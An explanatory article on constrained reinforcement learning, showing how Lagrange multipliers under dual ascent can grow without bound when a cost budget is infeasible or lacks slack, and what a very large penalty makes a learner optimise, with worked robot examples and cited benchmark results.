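# Unbounded Lagrange multiplier growth as a hidden maximal penalty in constrained reinforcement learning

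## Constraints, multipliers and penalties in reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping some measured quantity, such as collisions or motor wear, within a limit. The usual method multiplies this quantity by a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the reward. The multiplier rises while the quantity exceeds the limit and falls once the quantity drops below it. It can settle only if the program is able to learn some behaviour that stays within the limit. Otherwise, the multiplier keeps growing until the reward has almost no influence compared with the penalty. Training has then become ordinary reinforcement learning with an enormous penalty that nobody chose, and the program learns to do little except reduce the penalised quantity.

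### Reward, cost and budget

The program that learns, the agent, repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy, nowadays usually a neural network, to raise the expected cumulative reward, or expected return:

J_r(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

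Here E is the average over the episodes that π generates, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below one, that makes later rewards count for less. When episodes have a fixed length, many researchers drop the discount and add up the rewards. The standard mathematical model of this situation is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the reward and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

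A *constrained* Markov decision process has a separate cost signal as well, with its own expected sum J_c(π), and a budget d. The task becomes:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei assign a cost of 1 to every step on which a simulated robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone or touching a fragile object. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost budget is 25, so a policy complies if it averages at most 25 unsafe steps per episode. Because the budget applies to the average, a compliant policy can still have single episodes with a cost of 60.

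### A hand-chosen penalty or a stated budget

The designer can also handle cost without a budget, by choosing a constant weight λ and training on the fixed-λ objective, J_r − λJ_c. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can do this unmodified, because it only requires replacing the reward r at each step with r − λc.

λ is hard to choose. According to Ray and colleagues, no formula turns a safety requirement into the correct weight before training. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that a penalty coefficient sets a rate of exchange between the objective and the constraint, but the designer cares about the level the constraint reaches. Their example, from outside reinforcement learning, is a neural network in which at least half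 the parameters must be zero. A bisection search for the right coefficient took seven complete training runs, whereas a constrained method can reach the target in one.

A budget has the same units as the cost, so anyone can check whether the trained policy meets it. It also suits many safety requirements because, as Ray and colleagues argue, lowering the cost past a certain point no longer makes a system usefully safer, and the budget d marks that point. Ramirez and colleagues argue that budgets also improve accountability, because raising a budget visibly relaxes the requirement, while lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes it just as much but can be mistaken for routine tuning. They accept that a penalty is better for soft preferences, or when nobody can name a sensible threshold.

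The accountability argument depends on the budget being attainable. When it isn't, the declared budget d stays in the configuration file but no longer describes what training optimises.

### The Lagrangian and dual ascent

To enforce a budget with an ordinary learning algorithm, one folds the constraint into the objective. Charge the policy λ for each unit by which its expected cost exceeds d, and credit it at the same rate for each unit below. The result is the Lagrangian:

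L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

For a fixed policy, the λ that minimises L depends on whether the policy is within budget. If it is, the bracket is zero or negative, so a positive λ cannot lower L, and the minimum is J_r, at λ = 0. If the policy is over budget, L falls without limit as λ grows, so it has no minimum. Maximising the result over policies therefore reproduces the constrained problem exactly, since every policy in violation scores minus infinity. An unlimited multiplier is thus part of the formulation, because it is needed to rule out policies that exceed the budget.

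Algorithms take the two operations in the opposite order. For a given λ they look for the policy that maximises L, which is an ordinary learning problem with reward r − λc (the term λd is a constant and has no effect on which policy is best). Then they move λ to make L smaller. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_c − d), so a step of size η against it gives the dual ascent update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

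The name comes from textbooks that write the original problem as a minimisation, where the multiplier climbs. In practice, J_c is estimated from a batch of recent episodes, and the policy takes a few gradient steps between multiplier updates instead of being trained to completion. Ramirez and colleagues note that a fixed penalty is the special case η = 0.

Suppose a robot has two routes to its goal. The short route runs past hazards and has a return of 10 and a cost of 40. The long route has a return of 4 and a cost of 10. The cost budget is 25, the step size is 0.01, and λ starts at zero. With no penalty on cost, the robot takes the short route and exceeds the budget by 15, so the update raises λ to 0.01 × 15 = 0.15. The penalized return is then 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 4 for the short route and 4 − 0.15 × 10 = 2.5 for the long route. The robot takes the short route again and exceeds the budget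 by another 15, so λ rises to 0.30. The penalized return is now −2 for the short route and 1 for the long route, so the robot switches to the long route.

The two routes are worth the same at λ = 0.2. The best policy within the budget chooses each route half the time, for a return of 7 at a cost of exactly 25. Lowering the budget to 24 forces the robot to take the long route slightly more often, which reduces the best return to 6.8. The multiplier at the optimum, 0.2, is the return lost for each unit the budget is lowered.

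The return gained by allowing one more unit of cost varies a good deal between tasks. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained policies under a range of fixed multipliers on eight benchmark tasks and plotted return against cost, so the slope of the curve measures this gain. They also ran dual ascent at several cost budgets. On a task in which a simple robot moves to a series of goals, average return rose from 6.6 at a budget of 10 to 22.8 at a budget of 25, or roughly one unit of return for each unit of cost. When the same robot had to run in circles, the returns at those budgets were 42.4 and 41.8, a difference well within the variation between runs.

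λ can be interpreted as a price only at the optimum. During training, it is a running total of past violations multiplied by η, less whatever the floor at zero has cut off. This total may converge to the right price, but the update rule does not identify that price in advance or detect when none exists.

### From theory to standard baseline

Eitan Altman set out the theory of constrained Markov decision processes in a 1999 book, and Ray and colleagues call his framework the de facto standard for describing which policies are acceptable. Spoor and colleagues credit Vivek Borkar (2005) with introducing the multiplier update to actor-critic learning, where one model chooses actions and another estimates how good they are.

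The method reached deep reinforcement learning with Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, usually shortened to RCPO. Their algorithm trains the policy on r − λc and updates λ more slowly than the policy, within an upper limit. They tested it on six simulated robots, asking each to move forward while keeping average motor torque under 25% of the maximum, and compared the learned multiplier with four fixed ones. Results for four of the robots, as torque and then reward:

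| Multiplier | Swimmer | HalfCheetah | Humanoid | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.4%, 94.4 | 37.8%, 2989.5 | 28.6%, 617.1 | 24.6%, 3364.1 |
| 0.00001 | 37.4%, 65.1 | 40.8%, 2462.3 | 28.1%, 617.1 | 28.4%, 3198.9 |
| 0.1 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 13.87%, −0.4 | 28.5%, 1151.8 | 13.6%, 823.5 |
| 100 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 30.5%, 119.4 | 17.8%, 266.1 |
| Learned (RCPO) | 24%, 72.7 | 26.7%, 1547.1 | 24.3%, 606.1 | 25.2%, 591.6 |

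With a weight of 0.1, Swimmer stays well over the limit and HalfCheetah does not travel at all. No single weight in the comparison suits both robots, which is the strongest argument for learning the multiplier. The learned multiplier brings all four robots close to 25%, though HalfCheetah ends somewhat above it.

The comparison favors RCPO because the fixed weights jump from 0.00001 to 0.1, a factor of ten thousand, and a designer who searched that gap might well find one that works better. On Walker2d, the learned multiplier does badly. Training with no penalty already satisfied the limit and earned more than five times the reward. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge Walker2d as the exception to their claim of superior performance.

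In 2019, OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a suite of simulated robot tasks with separate reward and cost signals. Ray and colleagues supplied the baselines. They added a learned multiplier to two widely used training algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and compared the results with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a more elaborate method that recalculates its penalty from scratch at every policy update. To average over 18 environments, they divided each score by that of unconstrained PPO. PPO with a multiplier ended with a violation of 0.026 and a return of 0.24. CPO kept far more of the return, 0.784, but with a violation of 0.593 it was plainly not enforcing the budget. Ray and colleagues were surprised that the simpler method was the one that met the budget, and this result did much to establish it.

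The same benchmark includes an early example of a policy that only avoids cost. On the tasks with Doggo, a four-legged robot, PPO with a multiplier finished with almost no violation (0.021) and a normalised return of 0.0. Ordinary PPO learned to walk and scored well on these tasks, so the robot was capable of them. The reported scores cover return, violation and cost rate but not the multiplier, so they don't establish that a runaway multiplier was the cause. Walking is hard to learn, and even a moderate penalty early in training might prevent it.

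These baselines are still in everyday use. *On-Policy Algorithms*, part of the documentation for the popular software library OmniSafe, lists RCPO and versions of PPO and TRPO with a multiplier among the library's built-in benchmarks. Spoor and colleagues describe automatic multiplier updates, by dual ascent or the later PID control, as standard practice.

### What strong duality promises

Dual ascent swaps the order of two optimisations. The constrained problem minimises over the multiplier λ for each policy and then maximises over policies, while dual ascent finds the best policy for each λ and then minimises over λ. In a maximisation problem, the resulting dual value is never below the true optimum. The difference between them is the *duality gap*, and when it is not zero, no multiplier makes the penalised problem equivalent to the constrained one.

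Gaps are easy to construct. Ramirez and colleagues, for example, minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some level between 0 and 1. A penalty weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which violates the constraint, and a weight above 1 gives x = 0, where the sine is zero. The correct answer lies between these endpoints, and no weight produces it. Expected return is not a convex function of the policy either, so one might expect the same problem in reinforcement learning.

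Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this problem does not arise if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy has a cost strictly below the budget. Their proof describes a policy by how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Return and cost are weighted sums of these frequencies, and every blend of two policies' frequencies can be produced by a single policy. The curve of best attainable return against budget is therefore concave, with no dipped sections that no price can reach. For example, the robot can mix its two routes to reach every point on the straight line between (cost 10, return 4) and (cost 40, return 10).

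This holds when the agent may use any policy. For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues show that the error is proportional to how poorly the network approximates an arbitrary policy. They acknowledge that many networks in use approximate some policies poorly because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. A network that cannot represent going left half the time and right half the time cannot mix the routes by randomizing its actions.

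Even with no duality gap, the theorem covers only the value at the optimum, not the policies that training passes through. In the robot example, the robot has just switched to the long route at λ = 0.30. It is now 15 under budget, so λ falls to 0.15, the robot returns to the short route, λ rises back to 0.30, and the cycle repeats. The cost alternates between 40 and 10 and averages exactly 25, but the robot never follows the policy that solves the problem. A smaller step size keeps λ nearer to 0.2 and can bring the dual value arbitrarily close to 7, but the robot still alternates between the two routes, one of which breaks the budget. Paternain and colleagues also prove that dual ascent converges in a limited number of steps, but their bound applies to the dual value, and they assume that the learning algorithm comes close to the best policy at every λ. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*,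 Bista (2026) warns practitioners that Lagrangian methods do not guarantee zero violations during learning.

The remaining condition, that some policy has a cost strictly below d, is known as Slater's condition, and the margin is called the slack. The two-route robot has a slack of 15. If its budget is cut to 5, even the long route exceeds it with a cost of 10, so every update from then on increases λ. Paternain and colleagues mention infeasible problems only in passing, while discussing the limits of neural networks, and note that the multiplier has infinite norm in such problems.

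## When the multiplier settles and when it grows without limit

The long-run behaviour of λ depends on how the budget d compares with c_min, the lowest expected cost that any policy can reach. If c_min is below d, some policy stays strictly within the budget and the optimal λ is finite. If c_min is above d, λ rises for as long as training continues. If the two are equal, a policy can meet the budget exactly but cannot go below it, and λ may or may not settle.

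### Three policies and four budgets

A hypothetical robot has three policies. A has a return of 10 and a cost of 10, B has a return of 6 and a cost of 4, and C has a return of 0 and a cost of 2. The robot can also mix them by picking one at random at the start of each episode. Mixing B and C equally, for example, gives an average return of 3 and an average cost of 3.

For a given λ, the penalised returns J_r − λJ_c are 10 − 10λ for A, 6 − 4λ for B and −2λ for C. A is best when λ is below 2/3, B when it is between 2/3 and 3, and C when it is above 3. A mixture can match the best single policy only at λ = 2/3, where A and B tie, and at λ = 3, where B and C tie. The budget determines only whether λ rises or falls while the robot follows each policy, not which policy is best at a given λ.

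To find where λ stops, it helps to plot the highest value that the Lagrangian can take at each λ. This is the dual function:

g(λ) = max over π of [ J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d) ]

Dual ascent moves λ towards the minimum of g. Each policy contributes a straight line, which slopes down if the policy is over budget and up if it is under budget, and g is the maximum of these lines at each λ. With a budget of 5, the lines are 10 − 5λ, 6 + λ and 3λ. Here g falls until λ = 2/3 and rises afterwards, so the optimal multiplier λ* is 2/3 and the minimum of g is 6.67. The robot earns this return at a cost of exactly 5 by choosing A one time in six and B otherwise.

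| Budget | Lines for A, B and C | Optimal λ | Best policy within budget | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 − 5λ, 6 + λ, 3λ | 2/3 | 1/6 A, 5/6 B | 6.67 |
| 3 | 10 − 7λ, 6 − λ, λ | 3 | 1/2 B, 1/2 C | 3 |
| 2 | 10 − 8λ, 6 − 2λ, 0 | every λ ≥ 3 | C | 0 |
| 1 | 10 − 9λ, 6 − 3λ, −λ | none | none | none |

### With slack, the price has a ceiling

Suppose some policy π_s costs less than the budget by an amount s. Since g(λ) is a maximum over all policies, it is at least as high as the line for π_s alone:

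g(λ) ≥ J_r(π_s) + λs

The right-hand side rises without limit as λ grows, so g cannot keep falling and must reach its minimum at some finite λ*. Because the duality gap is zero, g(λ*) equals J_r*, the best return within the budget. Putting λ* into the inequality gives J_r* ≥ J_r(π_s) + λ*s, and therefore:

λ* ≤ (J_r* − J_r(π_s)) / s

The numerator is the return lost by switching from the best policy to π_s, and the denominator is the cost margin gained. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves this bound for constrained Markov decision processes by adapting an argument from a textbook on convex optimisation. Its constraint keeps a utility above a threshold rather than a cost below one, which only reverses some signs. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision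 Processes* (2023) draws on the same textbook and lists slack among the conditions under which an optimal multiplier exists.

Every policy with slack provides a valid ceiling on λ*, but some ceilings are much lower than others. With a budget of 5, C has a slack of 3 and a ceiling of 6.67/3 = 2.22. B has a slack of only 1 but gives up far less return, so its ceiling is 0.67/1 = 0.67, which equals λ*. With a budget of 3, B is over budget. C has a slack of 1 and a ceiling of 3/1 = 3, which again equals λ*.

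This ceiling depends on J_r*, which the designer doesn't know before solving the problem, so Ding and colleagues also use a looser one. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so no discounted return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), and λ* is at most 1/((1 − γ)s). With γ = 0.99 and a slack of 0.1, the looser ceiling is 1,000.

A small slack allows a very large multiplier but does not guarantee one, so the crude ceiling can be far too high. In the three-policy example, no return exceeds 10. With a budget of 2.1, C has a slack of 0.1, so the ceiling is 10/0.1 = 100. The optimal multiplier is still 3, because replacing some C with B still gains the robot 6 units of return for every 2 units of added cost.

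The optimal multiplier need not be unique even with slack. At a budget of exactly 4, B alone is the best policy and every λ from 2/3 to 3 minimises g. One more unit of budget would raise the robot's return by 2/3, and one unit less would lower it by 3, so the rate at which return changes depends on whether the budget rises or falls. Ding and colleagues prove the general relation between λ* and the slope of the best return as the requirement tightens, which covers corners like this one.

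The slack, s, also affects how quickly they can guarantee compliance. For one version of their algorithm, the average violation over T updates is at most (2/s + 4s)/((1 − γ)²√T). Reducing the slack from 0.1 to 0.01 raises 2/s + 4s from 20.4 to about 200, so the same guarantee takes roughly 96 times as many updates. Because this is an upper limit, a particular training run may do much better.

### A feasible budget with no slack

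When the budget is 2, C meets it exactly and every other policy exceeds it. J_c − d is then never negative, so raising λ lowers every policy's Lagrangian or leaves it unchanged. This means g, the maximum of these Lagrangians, cannot rise either. If some λ* minimises g, every larger λ does too. The set of optimal multipliers is therefore either unbounded or empty.

In the three-policy example, the set of optimal multipliers is unbounded. Dual ascent with exact costs raises λ until the robot switches to C, then stops because C's cost equals the limit of 2. If the robot estimates its cost from a few episodes, the estimates for C will scatter on both sides of 2 and λ will move up and down at random. λ cannot stay below 3 for long, because the robot then returns to B, whose violation raises λ again, but nothing limits how high λ can go. With a step size of 0.1 and estimates that are typically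 off by 1, λ will be roughly 10 above its starting point after 10,000 updates, and the expected distance grows with the square root of the number of updates.

Some problems with continuous actions have no optimal multiplier. Suppose a robot chooses a speed a between 0 and 1, earning a reward of a at a cost of 2 + a². If the budget is 2, the robot can meet it only by standing still. When the multiplier λ is above 1/2, the best speed is 1/(2λ), and its cost exceeds the budget by 1/(4λ²). This violation shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero, so every update raises λ. The dual function is 1/(4λ), which approaches its lower limit of zero without reaching it.

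Growth is slow in this case because each increase in λ makes the next one smaller. λ rises roughly in proportion to the cube root of the number of updates. With a step size of 0.1, it is about 4.2 after 1,000 updates and about 42 after a million. λ grows without limit even though the budget is feasible and the violation is shrinking toward zero.

Giving this robot a little slack makes λ* finite but not necessarily small. With a budget of 2 + s, where s is the slack, the best speed is √s and λ* is 1/(2√s). A slack of 0.01 gives a multiplier of 5, and a slack of 0.0001 gives 50. Unlike the three-policy robot's multiplier, this one grows without limit as the slack approaches zero.

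### An infeasible budget

When c_min exceeds d, let v = c_min − d be the smallest possible violation. Whatever policy the robot follows at a given moment, its cost is over budget by at least v. Each update therefore adds at least ηv to λ, and the floor at zero never comes into play. After k updates from a starting value λ₀:

λ_k ≥ λ₀ + kηv

The dual function has no minimum. If no policy earns more than J_max, then every policy's Lagrangian is at most J_max − λv, and so is g(λ). This bound falls to minus infinity as λ grows.

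The argument holds however well the robot learns. A better algorithm or a larger network might reduce the violation, but not below v, so it can only slow the growth. Noise in the cost estimates does not stop the growth either. A lucky batch of episodes may lower λ for one update, but if the estimates are right on average, λ still rises by an average of at least ηv per update.

A shrinking step size can make the growth hard to see. With v = 1 and a step size of 0.1/k at update k, the guaranteed rise in the multiplier is only 1.44 over the first million updates, though the multiplier still grows without limit.

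The three-policy robot illustrates the usual case of a constant step size. With a budget of 1, η = 0.1 and λ starting at zero, the robot first follows A, which is over budget by 9, so λ rises to 0.9. It then switches to B, which is over budget by 3, and λ gains 0.3 per update until it reaches 3 on the eighth update. At λ = 3, B and C tie. If the robot follows C from then on, it is over budget by 1 and λ gains 0.1 per update. λ is 102.2 after 1,000 updates and 1,002.2 after 10,000, just above the guaranteed minimums of 100 and 1,000.

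Conversely, a dual function that falls to minus infinity proves that the budget is infeasible. If any policy π complies with the budget, its Lagrangian is at least J_r(π) at every λ, so g can never fall below J_r(π). *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) states this result for a problem that minimises cost, where the dual function rises to plus infinity. Unbounded growth in λ does not by itself prove infeasibility. In the speed example, λ grows without limit, but the budget is feasible and g stays above zero.

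Infeasibility can depend on where an episode starts. A car that can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it starts 30 metres from an obstacle at that speed, no policy can prevent a collision by braking. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, use an emergency-braking task like this to argue for a separate constraint at every starting state. With a single budget on the average cost, low costs from easy starts can offset high costs from infeasible ones. They train a second neural network to output a multiplier λ(s) for each starting state s, and state that λ(s) goes to infinity wherever no policy can comply.

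Their proof uses the fact that the violation at such a state is always positive, so every update increases λ(s). This doesn't quite prove that λ(s) grows without limit, because increases of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are all positive but never add up to more than 1. The proof also needs a single positive minimum violation v that holds at every update. An infeasible budget d below c_min guarantees one, because no policy can bring the cost below c_min, so the violation is always at least c_min − d.

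*Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) shows the same steady growth in a different algorithm, which alternates between finding a good policy and projecting its pattern of state and action visits onto the set that the constraints allow. A running variable adds up the differences between the results of the two steps. When the constraints are unattainable, this variable diverges, and its change per iteration settles at the shortest shift of the constraints that would make them attainable. The designer can use this change to see how far, and in which direction, to relax the constraints. Dual ascent gives similar information for a single budget, since the rise in λ per update, divided by η, equals v once the robot has settled on its lowest-cost policy.

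### The last breakpoint

In the budget-1 example, λ passes 3 after eight updates, and C is the best policy from then on, whether λ is 4 or 102.2. Every problem with finitely many states and actions has a similar threshold, above which increasing λ doesn't change the best policy.

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the visit frequencies that policies can produce form a polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces. Return and cost are linear on it, so *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) can treat the constrained problem as a linear program. The penalised return is also linear at any given λ, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the polytope. The corners correspond to policies that always take the same action in the same state. A problem with 10 states and 4 actions has at most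 4¹⁰ of these, or about a million.

The dual function is consequently the highest of a finite number of straight lines. It is piecewise linear, with a breakpoint wherever one policy overtakes another, and a finite number of lines can cross only a finite number of times. To locate the last breakpoint, take the policy with the lowest cost, and if several share that cost, the one among them with the highest return. Call it π₀. A more expensive policy π can beat π₀ only while λ is below

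(J_r(π) − J_r(π₀)) / (J_c(π) − c_min)

The last breakpoint is the largest of these ratios. For the three-policy robot, π₀ is C, and the ratios are 10/8 = 1.25 for A and 6/2 = 3 for B, so the last breakpoint is 3 whatever the budget. Beyond it, g has a constant slope of d − c_min, which is positive when there is slack, zero when d = c_min, and negative when the budget is infeasible.

For a finite problem with slack, the last breakpoint of g is a second upper bound on λ*, because g is already rising beyond it. This is why λ* stays at 3 as the three-policy robot's budget approaches 2, while the crude slack bound goes to infinity.

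The last breakpoint may still be very high. If we add a fourth policy D with a return of 1 and a cost of 2.001, its cost is only 0.001 higher than C's, so λ has to reach 1,000 before the robot prefers C. Problems with millions of deterministic policies may well contain near-ties like this. With continuous actions, there may be no last breakpoint. For example, the robot that chooses its speed slows down a little more every time λ rises.

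If the budget is infeasible and λ has passed the last breakpoint, a perfect learner follows π₀, which has the highest return among the lowest-cost policies. This is a reasonable fallback, but it solves a slightly different problem, with a budget of c_min instead of d. Grontas and colleagues prove that, when the constraints are linear, the policy in their method similarly converges to the best one for the shifted, attainable constraints.

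Grontas and colleagues demonstrate this on a 25 × 25 grid with 45 obstacles, where an agent has to travel from one corner to the opposite one and each move has a 5% chance of ending in a random neighbouring cell. They limit the discounted frequency of collisions and also require a sufficiently short path. Both requirements are attainable with a collision limit of 0.0002, but not with a limit of 0.00002. At the lower limit, the agent mostly just avoids obstacles and heads for the destination only if it ends up nearby. When they also require a shorter path, the resulting policy appears to choose at random between an insufficiently safe route to the destination and wandering about in an obstacle-free area. When two constraints conflict, the closest attainable policy can therefore be a compromise that the designer would not want.

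Once the ranking of policies has stopped changing, raising λ from 4 to 4,000 makes no difference to a perfect learner, but it may affect a neural network that learns by small steps from noisy estimates, because the penalty dominates the numbers the network learns from.

### A high price, an overshoot or real divergence

The size of λ alone is not enough to tell whether a budget is feasible. λ is measured in return per unit of cost, so its value depends on the units of cost. If the designer counts cost in hundreds, a cost of 4 becomes 0.04 and a budget of 3 becomes 0.03, and the optimal multiplier λ* of the three-policy robot goes from 3 to 300, though the best policy stays the same. A large λ* can also reflect a real trade-off in which the last unit of cost adds a great deal of return.

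A learner that responds slowly can drive λ far above a modest λ*. Suppose the three-policy robot has a budget of 5, where λ* is 2/3, but learns only A for the first 100 updates. It is over budget by 5 on each update, so with η = 0.1, λ reaches 50. If the robot then learns to respond perfectly, it switches to C because λ is far above 3. C is 3 under budget, so λ falls by 0.3 per update and the robot earns nothing for the next 157 updates. It then follows B for 23 updates before λ drops below 2/3. The budget is feasible throughout, and λ does eventually return to near λ*.

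How far λ can overshoot depends on the learner. If the robot follows the best policy for the current λ at every update, the slack policy again provides a limit. The best policy's Lagrangian is at least that of π_s, and rearranging this gives:

J_c − d ≤ (J_r − J_r(π_s)) / λ − s

Once λ exceeds (J_max − J_r(π_s))/s, the right-hand side is negative. The robot is then under budget and λ has to fall, so λ can exceed this level by at most one update's increase. With a budget of 5 and C as the slack policy, the level is 10/3 (about 3.3).

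General results for dual methods with a constant step size agree. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Discrete Optimal Control* (2017) describes how the multiplier moves steadily closer to the optimal set while it is far away, and after finitely many updates reaches a neighbourhood whose size depends on the step size. The dual function may still get worse at individual updates. *Online Convex Optimization with Perturbed Constraints* (2019) credits Uzawa (1958) with showing that the optimal set is bounded when there is slack, and notes that this set attracts the multipliers and so keeps them bounded. It adds that this reasoning fails if the constraints change from round to round, because no single bound may hold for all the optimal sets. Repeatedly tightening the budget during training could cause the same problem.

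These guarantees rely on a learner that finds the best policy, or nearly the best, at each λ. Paternain and colleagues assume that the learner's Lagrangian falls short of the best by no more than a fixed amount δ, however large λ becomes. The slow robot does not meet this condition. At λ = 50, A has a Lagrangian of 10 − 250 = −240 and C has one of 150, a shortfall of 390, and the shortfall grows with every further update on A. If the robot never learned to leave A, λ would rise by 0.5 per update forever, even though λ* is 2/3. The multiplier can therefore grow without limit under a feasible budget with a finite λ*, just as it can under an infeasible budget. The cause may be a learner stuck on a policy that breaks the budget, a network that cannot represent a compliant policy, or a cost estimate that is always too high.

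Several convergence proofs avoid the difficulty by capping λ. Ding and colleagues clip λ to the interval from 0 to 2/((1 − γ)s) after each update. The upper limit is twice the crude ceiling on λ*, so the interval always contains λ*. Bai and colleagues, who scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, likewise prove that the optimal multipliers sum to at most 2/s and cap the sum during training at 4/s. In their test on a simulated queue, they set s to 0.2, which makes these limits 10 and 20.

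In both cases the reset, not the finite λ*, bounds the multiplier during training. The reset also depends on an estimate of the slack. Ding and colleagues consider slack a mild assumption, because designers usually know some policy that satisfies the constraint with some margin. That is plausible for a queue, where the operator can turn customers away, but less obvious for a robot that has to learn to walk before anyone knows the lowest constraint cost at which it can do so. If the assumed slack doesn't exist, the guarantees no longer apply, and if the budget is also infeasible, λ rises to the upper end of the interval and stays there.

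Ma and colleagues use λ(s) to mark the starting states from which no policy is safe, so they need to tell large multipliers from infinite ones. They read a multiplier of zero as a constraint that is not binding, a finite one as a constraint that is just met, and an infinite one as an infeasible state. No multiplier is infinite in practice, so they treat any multiplier above a threshold, which they call heuristic, as infinite. In their exploration tasks, the threshold is the average size of the gradient of the return divided by that of the cost, since the two gradients should cancel at an optimal finite λ. If the policy learns slowly, the multiplier of a feasible state could also rise above the threshold.

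Steady growth does not prove divergence either. With a budget of 3 and a step size of 0.001, the three-policy robot soon switches from A to B, which is over budget by 1. λ then rises by exactly 0.001 per update for more than 2,300 updates before it settles near 3. With a budget of 1, the robot ends up on C, which is also over budget by 1, and λ rises by exactly 0.001 per update forever.

Grontas and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own algorithm, where the change per iteration can stall at one value long before it reaches its limit. They report infeasibility only when the policy has almost stopped changing and still violates the constraints. Even this test can wrongly report infeasibility for dual ascent, because with a budget of 3 the robot follows B throughout those 2,300 updates.

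## What a very large multiplier makes the learner optimise

The policy update works the same way whether λ is converging to a finite value or growing without bound. Between multiplier updates λ is constant, so the policy trains on the fixed-λ objective J_r − λJ_c, which does not include the budget d. Writing the current value of λ into the reward function by hand would produce the same policy update.

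Dividing this objective by 1 + λ doesn't change which policy is best, and it gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), so the weights add up to one.

| λ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

At λ = 50, reward has about 2% of the weight. How much that matters depends on the units, because the optimal λ scales with the rewards, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel note in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020). A task with rewards in the thousands and costs of 0 or 1 may well need a λ of 50, and 2% of the weight is then enough. But if λ grows without bound, the reward's share of the weight approaches zero whatever the units.

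### Cost first, reward as a tie-break

Let π₀ again be the policy with the highest return among those with the lowest cost, c_min, and let π be the best policy at some λ. The comparison that limited the overshoot of λ, with π₀ in place of the slack policy, gives:

J_c(π) − c_min ≤ (J_r(π) − J_r(π₀)) / λ

If returns lie between 0 and 100, the best policy at λ = 50 has a cost at most 2 above the minimum, and at λ = 1,000 at most 0.1 above it. This bound shrinks to zero as λ goes to infinity, and in the limit reward affects only the choice between policies of equal cost.

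The inequality also gives a lower bound on reward. Its left-hand side cannot be negative, so J_r(π) is never below J_r(π₀). However large the penalty, a perfect learner gets at least as much reward as the best of the lowest-cost policies. A training run that gets less has not found the best policy for its λ.

Some designers want cost to come first. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work on problems such as collision avoidance, where they consider any positive cost budget too lenient. They derive a level of λ above which every possible cut in expected cost outweighs every possible gain in reward. Leaving out a correction specific to their method, the condition is:

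λ > R_max / ((1 − γ) γ^T H_Δ P_min)

R_max is the largest reward per step, H_Δ is the smallest difference between two cost values, P_min is the lowest probability of reaching a state that appears in the samples, and T is the step at which the cost occurs. With R_max and H_Δ both 1, P_min = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the level is about 2,700 for a cost 100 steps ahead and about 152,000 for a cost 500 steps ahead. These are worst-case figures, and the ranking of policies can stop changing at a much smaller λ, as it did at λ = 3 for the three-policy robot.

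Whether this limit is harmful depends on what the lowest-cost policies do. If a robot can avoid every hazard by going slightly out of its way, many policies have zero cost, and the learner can still use reward to choose the fastest of them. This may be why some methods still work with very large penalties. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) proposes a method, USL, with a hand-set penalty factor. When the factor is too small, the cost may not settle, but once it is large enough, increasing it further barely changes the learning curves.

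On other tasks, the return drops at much smaller multipliers. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on models that adapt to a task from their recent episodes instead of by further training. For each task, it looks for the largest multiplier up to which the final return stays above 75% of the return without a penalty. On CarGoal, where a simulated car drives to a goal, even the smallest multiplier, 0.3, is too large to meet this threshold.

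When the cost is motor power, a robot can minimise it by standing still, and the policies that do so barely differ in reward. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, trained a simulated four-legged robot called the Minitaur to walk at a target speed while using little power. For comparison, they also trained it with fixed weights on power and no extra reward for exceeding the target. With a target of 0.5 metres per second and a weight of 0.001, the robot walked at 0.63 metres per second and used about 251 watts. With a weight of 0.003, it stood still and used about 61 watts. A weight of 0.003 is large here only because the power values in watts are much larger than the speeds in metres per second.

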